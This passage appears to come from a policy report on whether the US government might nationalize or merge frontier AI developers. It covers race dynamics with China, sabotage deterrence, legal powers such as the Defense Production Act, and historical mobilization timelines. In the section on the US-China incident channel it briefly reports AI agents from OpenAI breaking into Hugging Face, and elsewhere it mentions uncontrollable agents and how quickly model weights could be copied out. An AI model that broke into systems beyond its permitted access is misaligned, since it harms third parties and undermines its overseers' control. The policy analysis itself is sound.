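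The Genesis Mission therefore created a shared platform for science and a set of partnerships. The order appropriated no money, which only Congress can do, gave officials no control over what the companies train, and did not set up a government laboratory to compete with them. The department could one day host a national AI project, since it has secure sites, supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets, but it lacks the frontier researchers and most of the chips.

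So far, rivalry has mostly been an argument for leaving the developers alone. Rendall and colleagues noted that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of falling behind. Trump also insists that the United States is leading. An official who believes both things will want the companies to go faster and will see little point in reorganizing them. If China clearly took the lead, the same official might conclude that private competition had failed. Fear of losing is therefore more likely to lead to consolidation when the country is already losing and a merger has the least time to work.

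### Would a national project provoke China?

Katzke, who had predicted soft nationalization with Cheng, later argued with Futerman that a national race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose (*The Manhattan Trap*, 2025). Such a race depends on two assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and act to survive. If both are true, they reasoned, China would regard an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it before it was finished.

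The United States could avoid that danger in three ways, none of them attractive. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but it would need so much power, equipment and staff that China would probably notice. Or China might think it could win without attacking, in which case the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety work. Protecting the research from Chinese spies would also give China more reason to use force, but if they can steal it, the project gives China much of what it was meant to keep from it.

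Katzke and Futerman described the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that the other side holds back. Restraint then beats racing when

$$10p > 2p + (1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

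A government would prefer to hold back if the chance of Chinese restraint were even slightly above 11 percent. But the result depends heavily on the 2 points assigned to a country that races alone. If racing alone were worth 9 points, the chance of Chinese restraint would have to be above 50 percent. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be the better choice. People who want a national project think victory would be worth a great deal, whereas Katzke and Futerman think war, loss of control or the end of American democracy would probably spoil it.

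*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from ideas about nuclear deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's AI work. They imagined the Commission's project as a compound in the American desert, full of chips obtained under the Defense Production Act. China could watch the compound by satellite and attack it, and many of the project's best researchers would have to be Chinese citizens. This is much more centralized than what the Commission had recommended, but close to what Aschenbrenner predicted.

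They expected rival states to sabotage any project that came close to giving one country a monopoly on power. A state would start by spying. It might then recruit insiders or hackers to spoil a training run quietly, attack the cooling or power supply openly, bomb the data centers, or threaten something unrelated to AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They thought burying the data centers would not help much, because construction could take three to five times as long and the builders would still be open to bribery and hacking.

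Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. The strikes show how exposed data centers are, though none was aimed at a superintelligence project. An attack on American soil would be far riskier for China, since the United States could answer with nuclear weapons, so Rendall and colleagues doubted that either country would go to war over research that still looked harmless. They thought the risk of war would rise sharply if one side could see that the other's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

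If Anthropic or OpenAI came close to superintelligence, China would have much the same reason to sabotage it as to sabotage a national project. But a national project would also make American intentions public and might give China a single target. It would probably be more secure too, which could be dangerous. Barnett and Scher pointed out that deterrence by sabotage works only if projects are secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt them. If the work moved into a sealed government compound, China would find it harder to tell how close the Americans were and might assume the worst.

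#### The reply that a race has already begun

Supporters of a national project can answer that restraint would gain little because the race is already under way. American companies are spending enormous sums to build superintelligence, and the military uses their models. Even Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" had started. If China already sees these projects as a national effort, merging them would not provoke it much more.

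The evidence that China itself is racing is weaker. Rendall and colleagues found little sign in China's public statements or actions that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither China nor the United States has adopted the level of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Washington has also loosened some of its chip export rules, which it would be very unlikely to do if it believed it was in a race for survival. But governments don't announce secret programs, so their public behavior can't fully settle whether they are racing.

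Beijing can treat OpenAI as a commercial competitor and leave the response to Chinese companies. But if Congress merged the American developers to achieve military superiority, Chinese leaders would find it much harder to keep their own developers separate. Those developers already have a reason to pool what they have, because US export rules keep them short of chips, and a war over Taiwan would give American developers the same reason. The argument that a merger would provoke China is therefore more convincing as a prediction of a rival Chinese project than of a missile attack. It applies much less to emergency powers that let officials stop a dangerous training run, because China has no reason to fear those.

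### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have also responded to powerful AI by talking to each other. Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue at their May 2026 summit in Beijing, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and scheduled the next talks for November, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

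In a November speech to an American audience, Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips. On November 19, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in China's state-run Global Times. Xi and Trump promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Neither government appears to have announced that the planned November round took place.

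Katzke and Futerman wanted an agreement each side could verify. The dialogue is far from that, because neither government has promised to limit its developers or let inspectors in. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

The channel could still prevent a misunderstanding. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. A prompt warning from Washington might calm them, but only if Washington knew about the intrusion. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require their own developers to report serious incidents. The Super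 Intelligence Force and Congress are already considering mandatory reporting. Avoiding a conflict with China gives the US government another reason to watch its developers more closely without taking them over.

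## How fast did governments mobilize in past wars?

In the two world wars, the US government took over working industries, made rival companies share technology and built new industries from almost nothing. These efforts left dated records, so we can measure their decision lag, control lag and integration lag. Few of them merged whole companies. For those that didn't, integration lag here runs from command to the first useful result, such as a bomb or a vaccine.

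### Radio, railroads and telephones in the First World War

On April 6, 1917, the day the United States declared war on Germany, President Woodrow Wilson ordered the Navy to take over the radio stations it needed and close the rest. A 1912 law already let him do this in wartime, provided the government compensated the owners. The Navy had its own network of stations and trained operators, so it could start using the private stations almost immediately.

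The Navy also solved a patent problem that the radio makers had not solved themselves. A good radio set needed inventions belonging to several companies, which had been suing each other over patents. The Navy promised to protect its suppliers against such claims, so they could build sets with one another's inventions. The owners got their stations back on March 1, 1920, but a lasting private consolidation had already begun. In October 1919, with the Navy's encouragement, General Electric had founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which absorbed the country's largest radio company and soon pooled the main patents.

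The government took much longer to seize the railroads. In August 1916, before the country entered the war, Congress gave Wilson the power to take them over, but he first let the companies try to coordinate traffic themselves through a Railroads' War Board, which they set up in April 1917. Each railroad still had its own revenue to protect, and federal law restricted how far they could pool traffic. By the end of the year, loaded freight cars stood idle for miles around the eastern ports. Wilson announced the takeover on December 26, almost nine months after the declaration of war, and it took effect two days later.

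Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran the railroads as director general. He immediately ordered them to operate as one national system and share their tracks and equipment, but most of the same people kept running the trains. Congestion continued at first, and in January 1918 the government closed most factories east of the Mississippi for several days, partly to free the rails for coal. McAdoo replaced the railroad presidents with federal managers in May, and the first locomotive built to his agency's standard design appeared in July. The companies got their railroads back on March 1, 1920.

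Wilson took over the telephone and telegraph companies last. Congress gave him the power on July 16, 1918, after telegraph workers threatened to strike. He used it on July 22, and Postmaster General Albert Burleson took charge at the end of the month. Burleson mostly left the companies' managers in place. He returned the lines a year later, well after the fighting ended.

After the United States entered the First World War, President Wilson took less than a day to decide to take over radio, 264 days to decide on the railroads and 472 to decide on the telephones. He lacked a suitable law only for the telephones. He could have seized the railroads for most of 1917 but preferred to see whether voluntary coordination would work. The Trump administration is now taking a similar approach to AI developers under the White House accord.

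### The Manhattan Project

Albert Einstein's letter warning that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible was dated August 2, 1939. The outbreak of war in Europe delayed its delivery, according to DocsTeach's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*. Alexander Sachs, an economist who informally advised Roosevelt, brought him the letter on October 11. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium within days, but it moved slowly. The government's first spending, in February 1940, was $6,000, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), an official history by the Energy Department's chief historian.

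Roosevelt did not approve production of a bomb until January 19, 1942, more than 27 months after he heard of Einstein's letter. Most of the delay came from doubt that a bomb was possible or would be ready in time to matter. A bomb would need a chain reaction driven by fast neutrons in uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, and nobody had enough of it for the necessary experiments. In 1939 Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, thought a bomb was unlikely. In May 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that a bomb could not be ready before 1945. The forecast proved correct, but it gave Vannevar Bush, who led the government's war research, little reason to think a bomb would affect the war.

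A British report changed Bush's mind in July 1941. It estimated that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and that one could be ready in about two years. Bush took this to Roosevelt on October 9. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and not to go beyond research and development without asking again, though histories sometimes treat the meeting as the approval of the project. Roosevelt gave his approval in January 1942, in a handwritten note telling Bush to keep the report in his own safe. The Department of Energy calls even this approval tentative. Roosevelt approved the detailed plans for the factories on December 28, 1942.

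Scientists made some progress before approval. Chemists at Berkeley discovered plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb, in February 1941. But two refugee physicists in Britain had calculated in early 1940 that a fairly small amount of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb, and American scientists were in touch with the British committee from that fall. If the US government had taken the British work seriously sooner, it could probably have saved several months, and perhaps a year. Germany, the enemy that had prompted the effort, surrendered ten weeks before the first test.

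The project won approval before it had a commander. The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District on August 13, 1942, under Colonel James Marshall, who knew nothing of nuclear physics and put off buying a factory site in Tennessee. Colonel Leslie Groves replaced him as head of the effort on September 17. Within two days, Groves had moved to acquire the site and obtained a higher priority for scarce materials. The first nuclear test was on July 16, 1945, about 34 months after his appointment.

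Groves gained speed by spending money on methods that might fail. In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders could not tell which of four ways of making bomb material would work, so they recommended pursuing all four. In November Groves and his colleagues dropped one and decided to build full-scale plants for the other three without the small trial plants that engineers would normally build first. According to Gosling, secrecy also let the project's leaders make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. The project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war.

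Some of the work did involve merging research groups. In early 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton began to bring reactor research from Columbia, Princeton and Berkeley together in Chicago, where Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on December 2. Groves decided on October 19, 1942 to create a separate laboratory for designing the bomb. Researchers began arriving at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in March 1943 and started design work in April. Even with strong leadership and almost unlimited money, the new laboratory took about six months to begin its main task. It went through a major reorganization in July 1944, after its first plutonium design failed.

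The companies stayed separate. DuPont, a chemical manufacturer, resisted at first but later agreed and built the plutonium plant as a contractor. The government got the engineers it needed without owning the firm.

### How rival companies shared the secrets of rubber

Synthetic rubber is the closest precedent for combining rival laboratories. The United States imported nearly all its rubber from Southeast Asia, and Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off 97 percent of the supply. Armies needed rubber mainly for tires. The best substitute was Buna S, a synthetic rubber made from butadiene and styrene. Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American rights to it through a prewar deal with the German chemical company I.G. Farben.

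The US government had failed to prepare for a rubber shortage. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* (Field, 2023) puts much of the blame on Jesse Jones, who controlled the federal lending agencies. A plan based on Standard's proposal was ready by November 1940, but Jones canceled it in February 1941 because he saw no emergency that justified the cost. After protests, he proposed that each of the four big tire companies build a small plant with a capacity of 2,500 tons a year. The country used almost 800,000 tons of natural rubber that year.

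On December 19, 1941, 12 days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Standard and the tire companies (Firestone, Goodrich, Goodyear and U.S. Rubber) agreed to share patents and technical information under the Rubber Reserve Company, the government body in charge of the program.

To get companies to share their patents, the government could have seized the patents and let the owners sue for compensation, or forced the patents into a common pool and settled the payments later. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee, explains that the government chose to negotiate. Its main advantage was that it owned the new factories and paid for everything they made. Companies had to open their own related patents to use the Buna patents for free, and had to grant rights to any resulting inventions before the government would pay for their research.

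Officials used compulsion once, when they seized the Buna patents as German property. Standard disputed the seizure, but in 1943 it granted the government a free license for the life of the patents.

After the December agreement came separate agreements for styrene in March 1942, for the recipes that turn raw rubber into tires in July, and for butadiene on September 5, almost nine months after Pearl Harbor. None of these agreements merged the companies. Each company kept its own staff and laboratories and operated separate plants owned by the government.

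Solo thought the sharing worked tolerably among a few large firms but badly beyond them. For butadiene and styrene, information passed through a single technical adviser, who also directed a research institute and settled patent disputes part-time. A company could ask for useful data only if it already knew that a rival had the data, and it had to justify every request.

The payment terms made things worse. The government covered each producer's costs and added a fixed royalty of an eighth of a cent per pound of butadiene. The producer owed part of that royalty to any company whose patented process it used. A producer that adopted a rival's better process would therefore lose some of its royalty and gain nothing from the lower costs, because the government covered its costs anyway.

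By the summer of 1942, companies were complaining that officials would not consider their competing processes for the program, and Congress voted to create an independent rubber agency. Roosevelt vetoed the bill on August 6 and appointed three advisers, led by the financier Bernard Baruch, to review the program. In September he accepted their advice to put one person in charge and chose William Jeffers, a railroad president. The government had reached the first sharing agreement in 12 days, but it took about nine months to get a single effective leader.

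Production then rose quickly. American plants made about 230 tons of general-purpose synthetic rubber in 1941, fewer than 4,000 in 1942, about 180,000 in 1943, 670,000 in 1944 and 720,000 in 1945. One of the first large plants started up in Institute, West Virginia, in the spring of 1943. Time's *Here Comes Synthetic* called it the largest single unit in the world, with a capacity of 90,000 tons a year.

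That plant had a head start because Union Carbide, which supplied its butadiene, had begun in August 1940 to develop a process for making the chemical from alcohol. According to the West Virginia Encyclopedia, the company perfected the process within six months, and the government authorized a factory in August 1941. After Pearl Harbor, officials only had to enlarge an existing plan. Most other butadiene plants were to use petroleum, with methods that nobody had tried at full scale. Solo noted that the alcohol plants proved quicker to build.

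The country could also have prepared early in a much simpler way, by stockpiling natural rubber. Field calculated that another 1.34 million tons could have replaced everything the synthetic plants made during the war, at a fraction of the cost. Even with the plants running, the country almost ran out of natural rubber in 1944, because manufacturers had to blend some of it into nearly every product.

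Solo's harsh criticisms can be reconciled with the program's success in creating a major industry in about three years. Most of the job was to build many copies of existing processes, which companies could do without seeing all of each other's secrets. Poor information sharing did more harm to the search for better processes.

### From cars to tanks and bombers

American carmakers built nearly four million cars in 1941, while the government was urgently trying to rearm. The companies did not want to give up a booming market, and officials had asked only for gradual cuts. After Pearl Harbor, the government froze sales of new cars on January 1, 1942, and the new War Production Board soon ordered an end to production. Ford built its last civilian car 65 days after the attack, on February 10.

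It was easier to stop making cars than to start making something else. Most machines in a car factory could make only one part. Field describes how plants had to shut down and replace their tools, and how workers and managers then had to learn to make unfamiliar products. Manufacturing productivity fell sharply between 1941 and 1942 and recovered only partly in 1943. Total American military production peaked in the last quarter of 1943, about 21 months after the last civilian cars were made.

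The companies that had begun early were ready much sooner. Chrysler agreed in August 1940 to build and run a tank factory near Detroit. It completed its first tank the following April and was in regular production when Japan attacked. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941 and produced its first complete bomber there in September 1942. Even with that early start, the plant did not reach its goal of one bomber an hour until 1944.

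The carmakers stayed separate here too. They formed a council to share information about tools and production methods, and each took its own government contracts.

### Vaccines without a war

Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop and deliver Covid vaccines, is a peacetime comparison. The government declared a public health emergency on January 31, 2020, and President Trump announced the program 105 days later, on May 15. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, was its chief scientific adviser, and General Gustave Perna managed operations. Regulators authorized the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, 210 days after the announcement, on December 11.

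The government did not take over or merge any vaccine makers. It supported six candidates and paid companies to manufacture doses before trials had shown whether the vaccines worked, so that a successful one would be available immediately. It also used priority orders under the Defense Production Act to get the companies scarce supplies. Pfizer took no government money for development, but the government ordered 100 million doses from it in advance.

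Earlier work made much of this speed possible. Scientists had spent decades developing the messenger RNA technology behind the first two vaccines and years studying related coronaviruses. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on March 16, two months before Warp Speed began.

Using separate companies also protected the program against failure. On the day regulators authorized Pfizer's vaccine, Sanofi and GSK announced that their vaccine would be delayed because it had produced too weak an immune response in older people. If officials had merged the six efforts in May and chosen the Sanofi-GSK design, the first vaccine would have come much later.

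Delivery was slower than development. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December, but only about three million had received a first dose by then.

### The lags compared

| Case | Trigger | Decision lag | Control lag | Integration lag, or time to a useful result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio stations | US enters the war, April 6, 1917 | Less than a day | About a day | Short, because the stations already worked |
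| Railroads | US enters the war, April 6, 1917 | 264 days | 2 days | About 6 months to the first standard locomotive |
| Telephone and telegraph | US enters the war, April 6, 1917 | 472 days | About 10 days | Service continued under the companies' own managers |
| Manhattan Project | Roosevelt hears of Einstein's letter, October 11, 1939 | 831 days to approval of production | 241 days to the appointment of Groves | 1,033 days to the first test |
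| Synthetic rubber | Pearl Harbor, December 7, 1941 | 12 days to the first sharing agreement | About 9 months to a single director | About 6 months to the first large plants, and over a year to high output |
| Car industry | Pearl Harbor, December 7, 1941 | About 6 weeks | About 3 weeks to the last civilian cars | About 21 months to peak US military production |
| Operation Warp Speed | Public health emergency, January 31, 2020 | 105 days | Days for contracts and supplies; companies kept control of their work | 210 days to the first authorized vaccine |

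The decision lags depend heavily on which event counts as the trigger. The rubber agreement came very soon after Pearl Harbor, but 545 days after the French armistice of June 1940. France's defeat could also count as the trigger, because it led Congress to expand the government's powers to stockpile materials. For the railroads, the choice of trigger can make the lag look too long, since the congestion that made the takeover necessary built up over several months.

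A government can take command in days if it has working equipment and a suitable law. Wilson had both when he took over radio, and officials who took over financial companies in 2008 were in a similar position. Command took longest in the bomb and rubber programs, where the government first had to create an organization.

Results took months or years in every case that required something new. Preparation explains much of the difference in speed, as Chrysler's tanks and Union Carbide's butadiene show. Even simple preparation, such as a law, a tested process or a list of people who could take charge, sometimes saved more time than a large budget did later. But preparation made little difference until a president was willing to use it, as Wilson's delay over the railroads shows.

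### What these cases can and cannot tell us about AI

These cases make governments look faster than they usually are, because people mostly remember successful mobilizations. Germany also worked on nuclear fission and was little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start. In 1942 Congress provided $45 million for a program based largely on guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, and Field judged that the money came too late. The US government also hoped to get up to 100,000 tons of wild rubber from Latin America that year, but even in 1944 it received fewer than 33,000. A fair estimate for AI has to allow for a rushed national project producing very little.

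Most of the successful programs also made physical goods, and their slowest step was building or refitting factories. AI developers already have data centers full of chips, and a chip can switch from training one company's model to running another's on the same day if the software is compatible. A government could therefore redirect existing computers in far less than the 21 months the car conversion took. It could also put existing models to military use very quickly.

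Deciding to act on AI could easily take as long as deciding to build the atomic bomb did. Roosevelt's advisers did not know whether a bomb was possible, and several committees gave them cautious answers. Officials today may have to judge claims about an AI system that only its developer has tested. But they would not have to wait for experiments with a material that hardly existed in pure form, and government testers with access to the system could learn a good deal in days or weeks.

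The control lag is harder to predict because it depends partly on whether staff cooperate. Railroad workers kept running the same trains under government control in 1918. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, and some had fled the Nazis. AI researchers might quit, so officials could take control of the data centers within days and still lack the staff to use them well.

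Integration would probably be the slowest step for AI, and the rubber program best illustrates why. Companies could exchange files within hours, but much of what makes a training run succeed is practical knowledge that engineers have never fully written down. Each developer would also have reason to hold something back if it expected to compete again after the emergency. In the rubber program, competent engineers from different oil companies disagreed about which process was best, and Solo found that their disagreements followed company lines. Without its own experts, a government choosing between OpenAI's methods and Google's would have to rely on people with a stake in the answer.

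Groves postponed such choices by funding several methods at once. A joint AI project could do the same with small experiments, but not with its largest training run if the merger was meant to put all the chips behind one model. The project would have to choose one approach, and most of the researchers would then have to learn an unfamiliar system. The project might progress more slowly in its first months than the separate companies would have, as happened with factory productivity in 1942.

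Los Alamos took six months to start its main work, and it began with a new laboratory and a common enemy. A merger of several AI developers could save time by using existing offices and computers, but it would also have to reconcile different management, software and safety rules. A reasonable guess is that the merged project would need six months to a year to work as one organization, or longer if important staff refused to join. Officials who wanted faster results could start with a sharing agreement among separate companies, as the rubber program did. This would bring some of the benefit within weeks, but the developers could still race each other.

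## What can a government do in days, and what takes months?

A US president can restrict a frontier developer within hours, but no current law lets him simply take one over. The powers he can use that quickly can stop sales or put the government ahead of other customers. Buying a developer would take money that only Congress can provide, and merging two would take months of work by employees who are free to resign.

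### US powers, from fastest to slowest

Export controls work fastest. The Commerce Department can tell a company by letter that it needs a license for a particular product, and Congress exempted such decisions from most of the usual requirements for public notice and court review. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which is why the June directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, as National Law Review noted. The department could go further and keep foreign researchers away from a model still in training, but it could not tell the remaining Americans what to train next.

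The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is nearly as quick. Once a president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can freeze foreign property and block deals with foreigners the same day. He could stop a developer from renting chips in the Gulf, or freeze the shares that the Abu Dhabi firm MGX holds. But a freeze doesn't transfer ownership. The act allows confiscation only when the United States is fighting or has been attacked, and only from foreigners who had a part in the fighting or the attack, so a president couldn't use it to take American shareholders' stakes.

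The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office order an inventor to keep an invention secret when a defense agency thinks publishing it would harm national security. About 6,000 such orders are in force, and breaking one can mean two years in prison. But the power covers only inventions in patent applications, so it doesn't reach AI developers' most valuable training methods, which they keep as trade secrets.

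*A DPA for the 21st Century*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, describes the many separate powers in the Defense Production Act (DPA) to correct the act's reputation as a law for nationalizing industry. The most common is the priority order, which makes a company serve the government before its other customers. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this power well established and notes that agencies already use it to buy software. Commerce Department rules normally give a company 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject an order, but as little as six hours in some emergencies.

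The same section of the act goes much further. It lets the president force a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government rationed metals this way during the Korean War, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cited. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explained that before using this power to control civilian supplies, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market. That finding would be easy to make for AI chips if Taiwan were blockaded, but harder to make just because several companies were training similar models.

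Much depends on whether the government orders something the company already makes. Rozenshtein thought the act's wording slightly favored the government if it wanted the same Claude under different contract terms. The government would have a weaker case if it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model without safeguards, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and the act does not clearly require companies to supply things they don't ordinarily make. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, said that no administration had used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, according to Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). An order to hand over weights or join a competitor's training run would be even further from what developers sell.

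A developer would probably obey such an order under protest, since refusal is a crime, and ask a judge to suspend it, which Rozenshtein noted courts can sometimes do within days. He also thought the legal uncertainty could help the government, because a credible threat may change a company's behavior without an order. Threatening Anthropic in February did not work, and officials apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week, Lawfare reported.

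Bullock et al. (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, ranked the DPA, export controls and IEEPA among the most promising existing powers. They ranked a section of the Communications Act of 1934 lower. In a declared emergency, it lets a president close or take control of radio stations and other devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, which, read literally, could include computers. But the memo was about overseeing AI developers, which requires much less legal authority than running them.

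#### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA expires on December 11, 2026. Congress moved the date from September 30 in a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026), which Trump signed on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported on December 3 that the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap, to March 31. Congress could extend the DPA in the same bill.

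The Defense Production Act has lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The first lapse covered the whole Gulf War. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though they can arguably still place priority orders under some existing contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The section most useful for a consortium, which covers voluntary agreements among companies, has no expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025).

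A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April would renew the act for five years but allow priority and allocation orders only during a declared national, natural or public health emergency. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would also limit government control of the civilian distribution of any material to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days. That would be long enough to ration chips for one large training run, but not for a permanent national project.

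### What the Korean War settled

North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950, and President Truman signed the Defense Production Act 75 days later, on September 8. The original act included a power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Today's act therefore lacks the power most useful for taking over a developer.

On April 8, 1952, hours before a steel strike was due to begin, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf, so the takeover was complete overnight. The companies' lawyers went to a judge's house that evening to challenge the seizure. A district judge ruled against Truman on April 29, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills for the time being. The government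 had held them for 55 days when the Supreme Court struck down the seizure, six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* on June 2.

The requisition power was still in force then, but the government's lawyers argued that it was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. Truman relied on the general powers of his office instead.

Sawyer could return the mills much as he had found them. But if a court struck down the seizure of an AI developer after 55 days, officials would have had plenty of time to copy its weights and study its code. A judge could order them to delete the copies, but the owners would struggle to check that they had, and engineers who had learned the training methods would still know them.

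#### Seizing a developer with and without Congress

Courts still rely on the separate opinion that Justice Robert Jackson wrote in the steel case. He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His power is then at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which events may matter more than legal theory.
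3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. He can then rely only on powers that the Constitution gives to him and that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had passed several laws on when the government could seize property and Truman had followed none of them.

If Congress ordered the Treasury to acquire two AI developers, the seizure itself would take days. The owners could demand fair compensation, and they might argue that training a model is a form of protected speech, which is unsettled law. They would have few other legal grounds for a challenge. The delay would come earlier, while Congress debated the bill. But in the 2008 financial crisis, Congress approved $700 billion for the banks 13 days after the Treasury requested it, even though the House voted down the first version.

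Without a new law, government lawyers would look for an existing one they could interpret broadly. They might argue that the allocation power in the Defense Production Act (DPA) authorizes the president to direct a developer's computers and staff. But the Supreme Court has become skeptical of executive claims to vast powers based on vague wording, and in early 2026 it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein expected the same skepticism toward ambitious uses of the DPA.

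If the president claimed a power of his own, as Truman did, the owners would have a good case that the seizure belonged in the third category. Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953 but kept narrower laws under which the government can take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory military order. A judge could reasonably conclude that Congress meant to allow seizure only on those terms, and a developer could avoid seizure under those laws by filling the order. Government lawyers would reply that nobody was thinking about AI in 1953, so the seizure falls in the twilight zone. The government's argument would be much stronger during a major war.

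Compensating the owners would be another problem. Justice William O. Douglas reasoned in the steel case that only Congress could authorize a seizure, because only Congress could pay for it. The steel mills would have cost the government far less than a frontier developer would today.

### How Britain and the Netherlands acted

On March 27, 2025, British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, announced plans that could close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in Britain making steel from iron ore. Jingye then stopped ordering enough raw material to keep them running, and a blast furnace that goes cold is very hard to restart. The government recalled Parliament for Saturday, April 12, and both houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, which became law that evening.

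The act let the business secretary direct how the company used its plant, send officials in by force if necessary, and prosecute managers who disobeyed. Officials arranged coal and iron ore shipments within days, and the furnaces stayed lit. The act left Jingye as the owner, so the government did not have to agree on a price before it took control. But it had to pay for materials and wages, which cost more than £200 million in about the first six months.

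The Dutch government was just as quick with Nexperia, a maker of simple chips for cars and appliances. The Chinese company Wingtech owned it, and officials feared that Nexperia's chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. On September 30, 2025, the economy minister used a 1952 law that no minister had used before to give himself a veto over the company's important decisions. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive the next day and soon put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent manager.

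China responded on October 4 by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged most of the company's chips. Carmakers in several countries warned that they would run out of chips. The Chinese unit told its staff to ignore instructions from the Dutch headquarters, and the headquarters stopped sending it silicon wafers. After talks with Beijing, the minister suspended his order on November 19, 50 days after issuing it. The court's measures against the chief executive stayed in place, and the company was still divided months later.

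In both countries the government took command without buying anything, so an American emergency law modelled on Britain's would be much faster and cheaper than a purchase. It would work best on a developer whose people and computers are all in the United States. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and if the US government took command of it against Britain's wishes, it could end up controlling only part of the laboratory, as the Dutch government ended up controlling only part of the company it took command of.

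### Merging two developers

Suppose the legal problems are solved and the government wants to merge two fictional developers, Alder and Birch. Each employs about 5,000 people and is worth $1 trillion. Alder trains its models on rented Nvidia chips, and Birch uses chips that Google designed.

Officials would first want the model weights. If Alder's best model has 2 trillion parameters and stores each one in 2 bytes, copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take

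$$\frac{2\times10^{12}\times 2\times 8\ \text{bits}}{10^{10}\ \text{bits per second}} = 3{,}200\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 53 minutes. A disgruntled employee could copy it equally fast, so officials would have to restrict access before announcing the merger, with help from the few administrators who control the systems. Protecting the weights from a determined foreign state is a much larger job. Hastings-Woodhouse cited a RAND report's finding that companies may be unable to do it without government help. Since that probably means new buildings, hardware and staff rules, a reasonable guess is that it would take years.

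#### Staff who can leave

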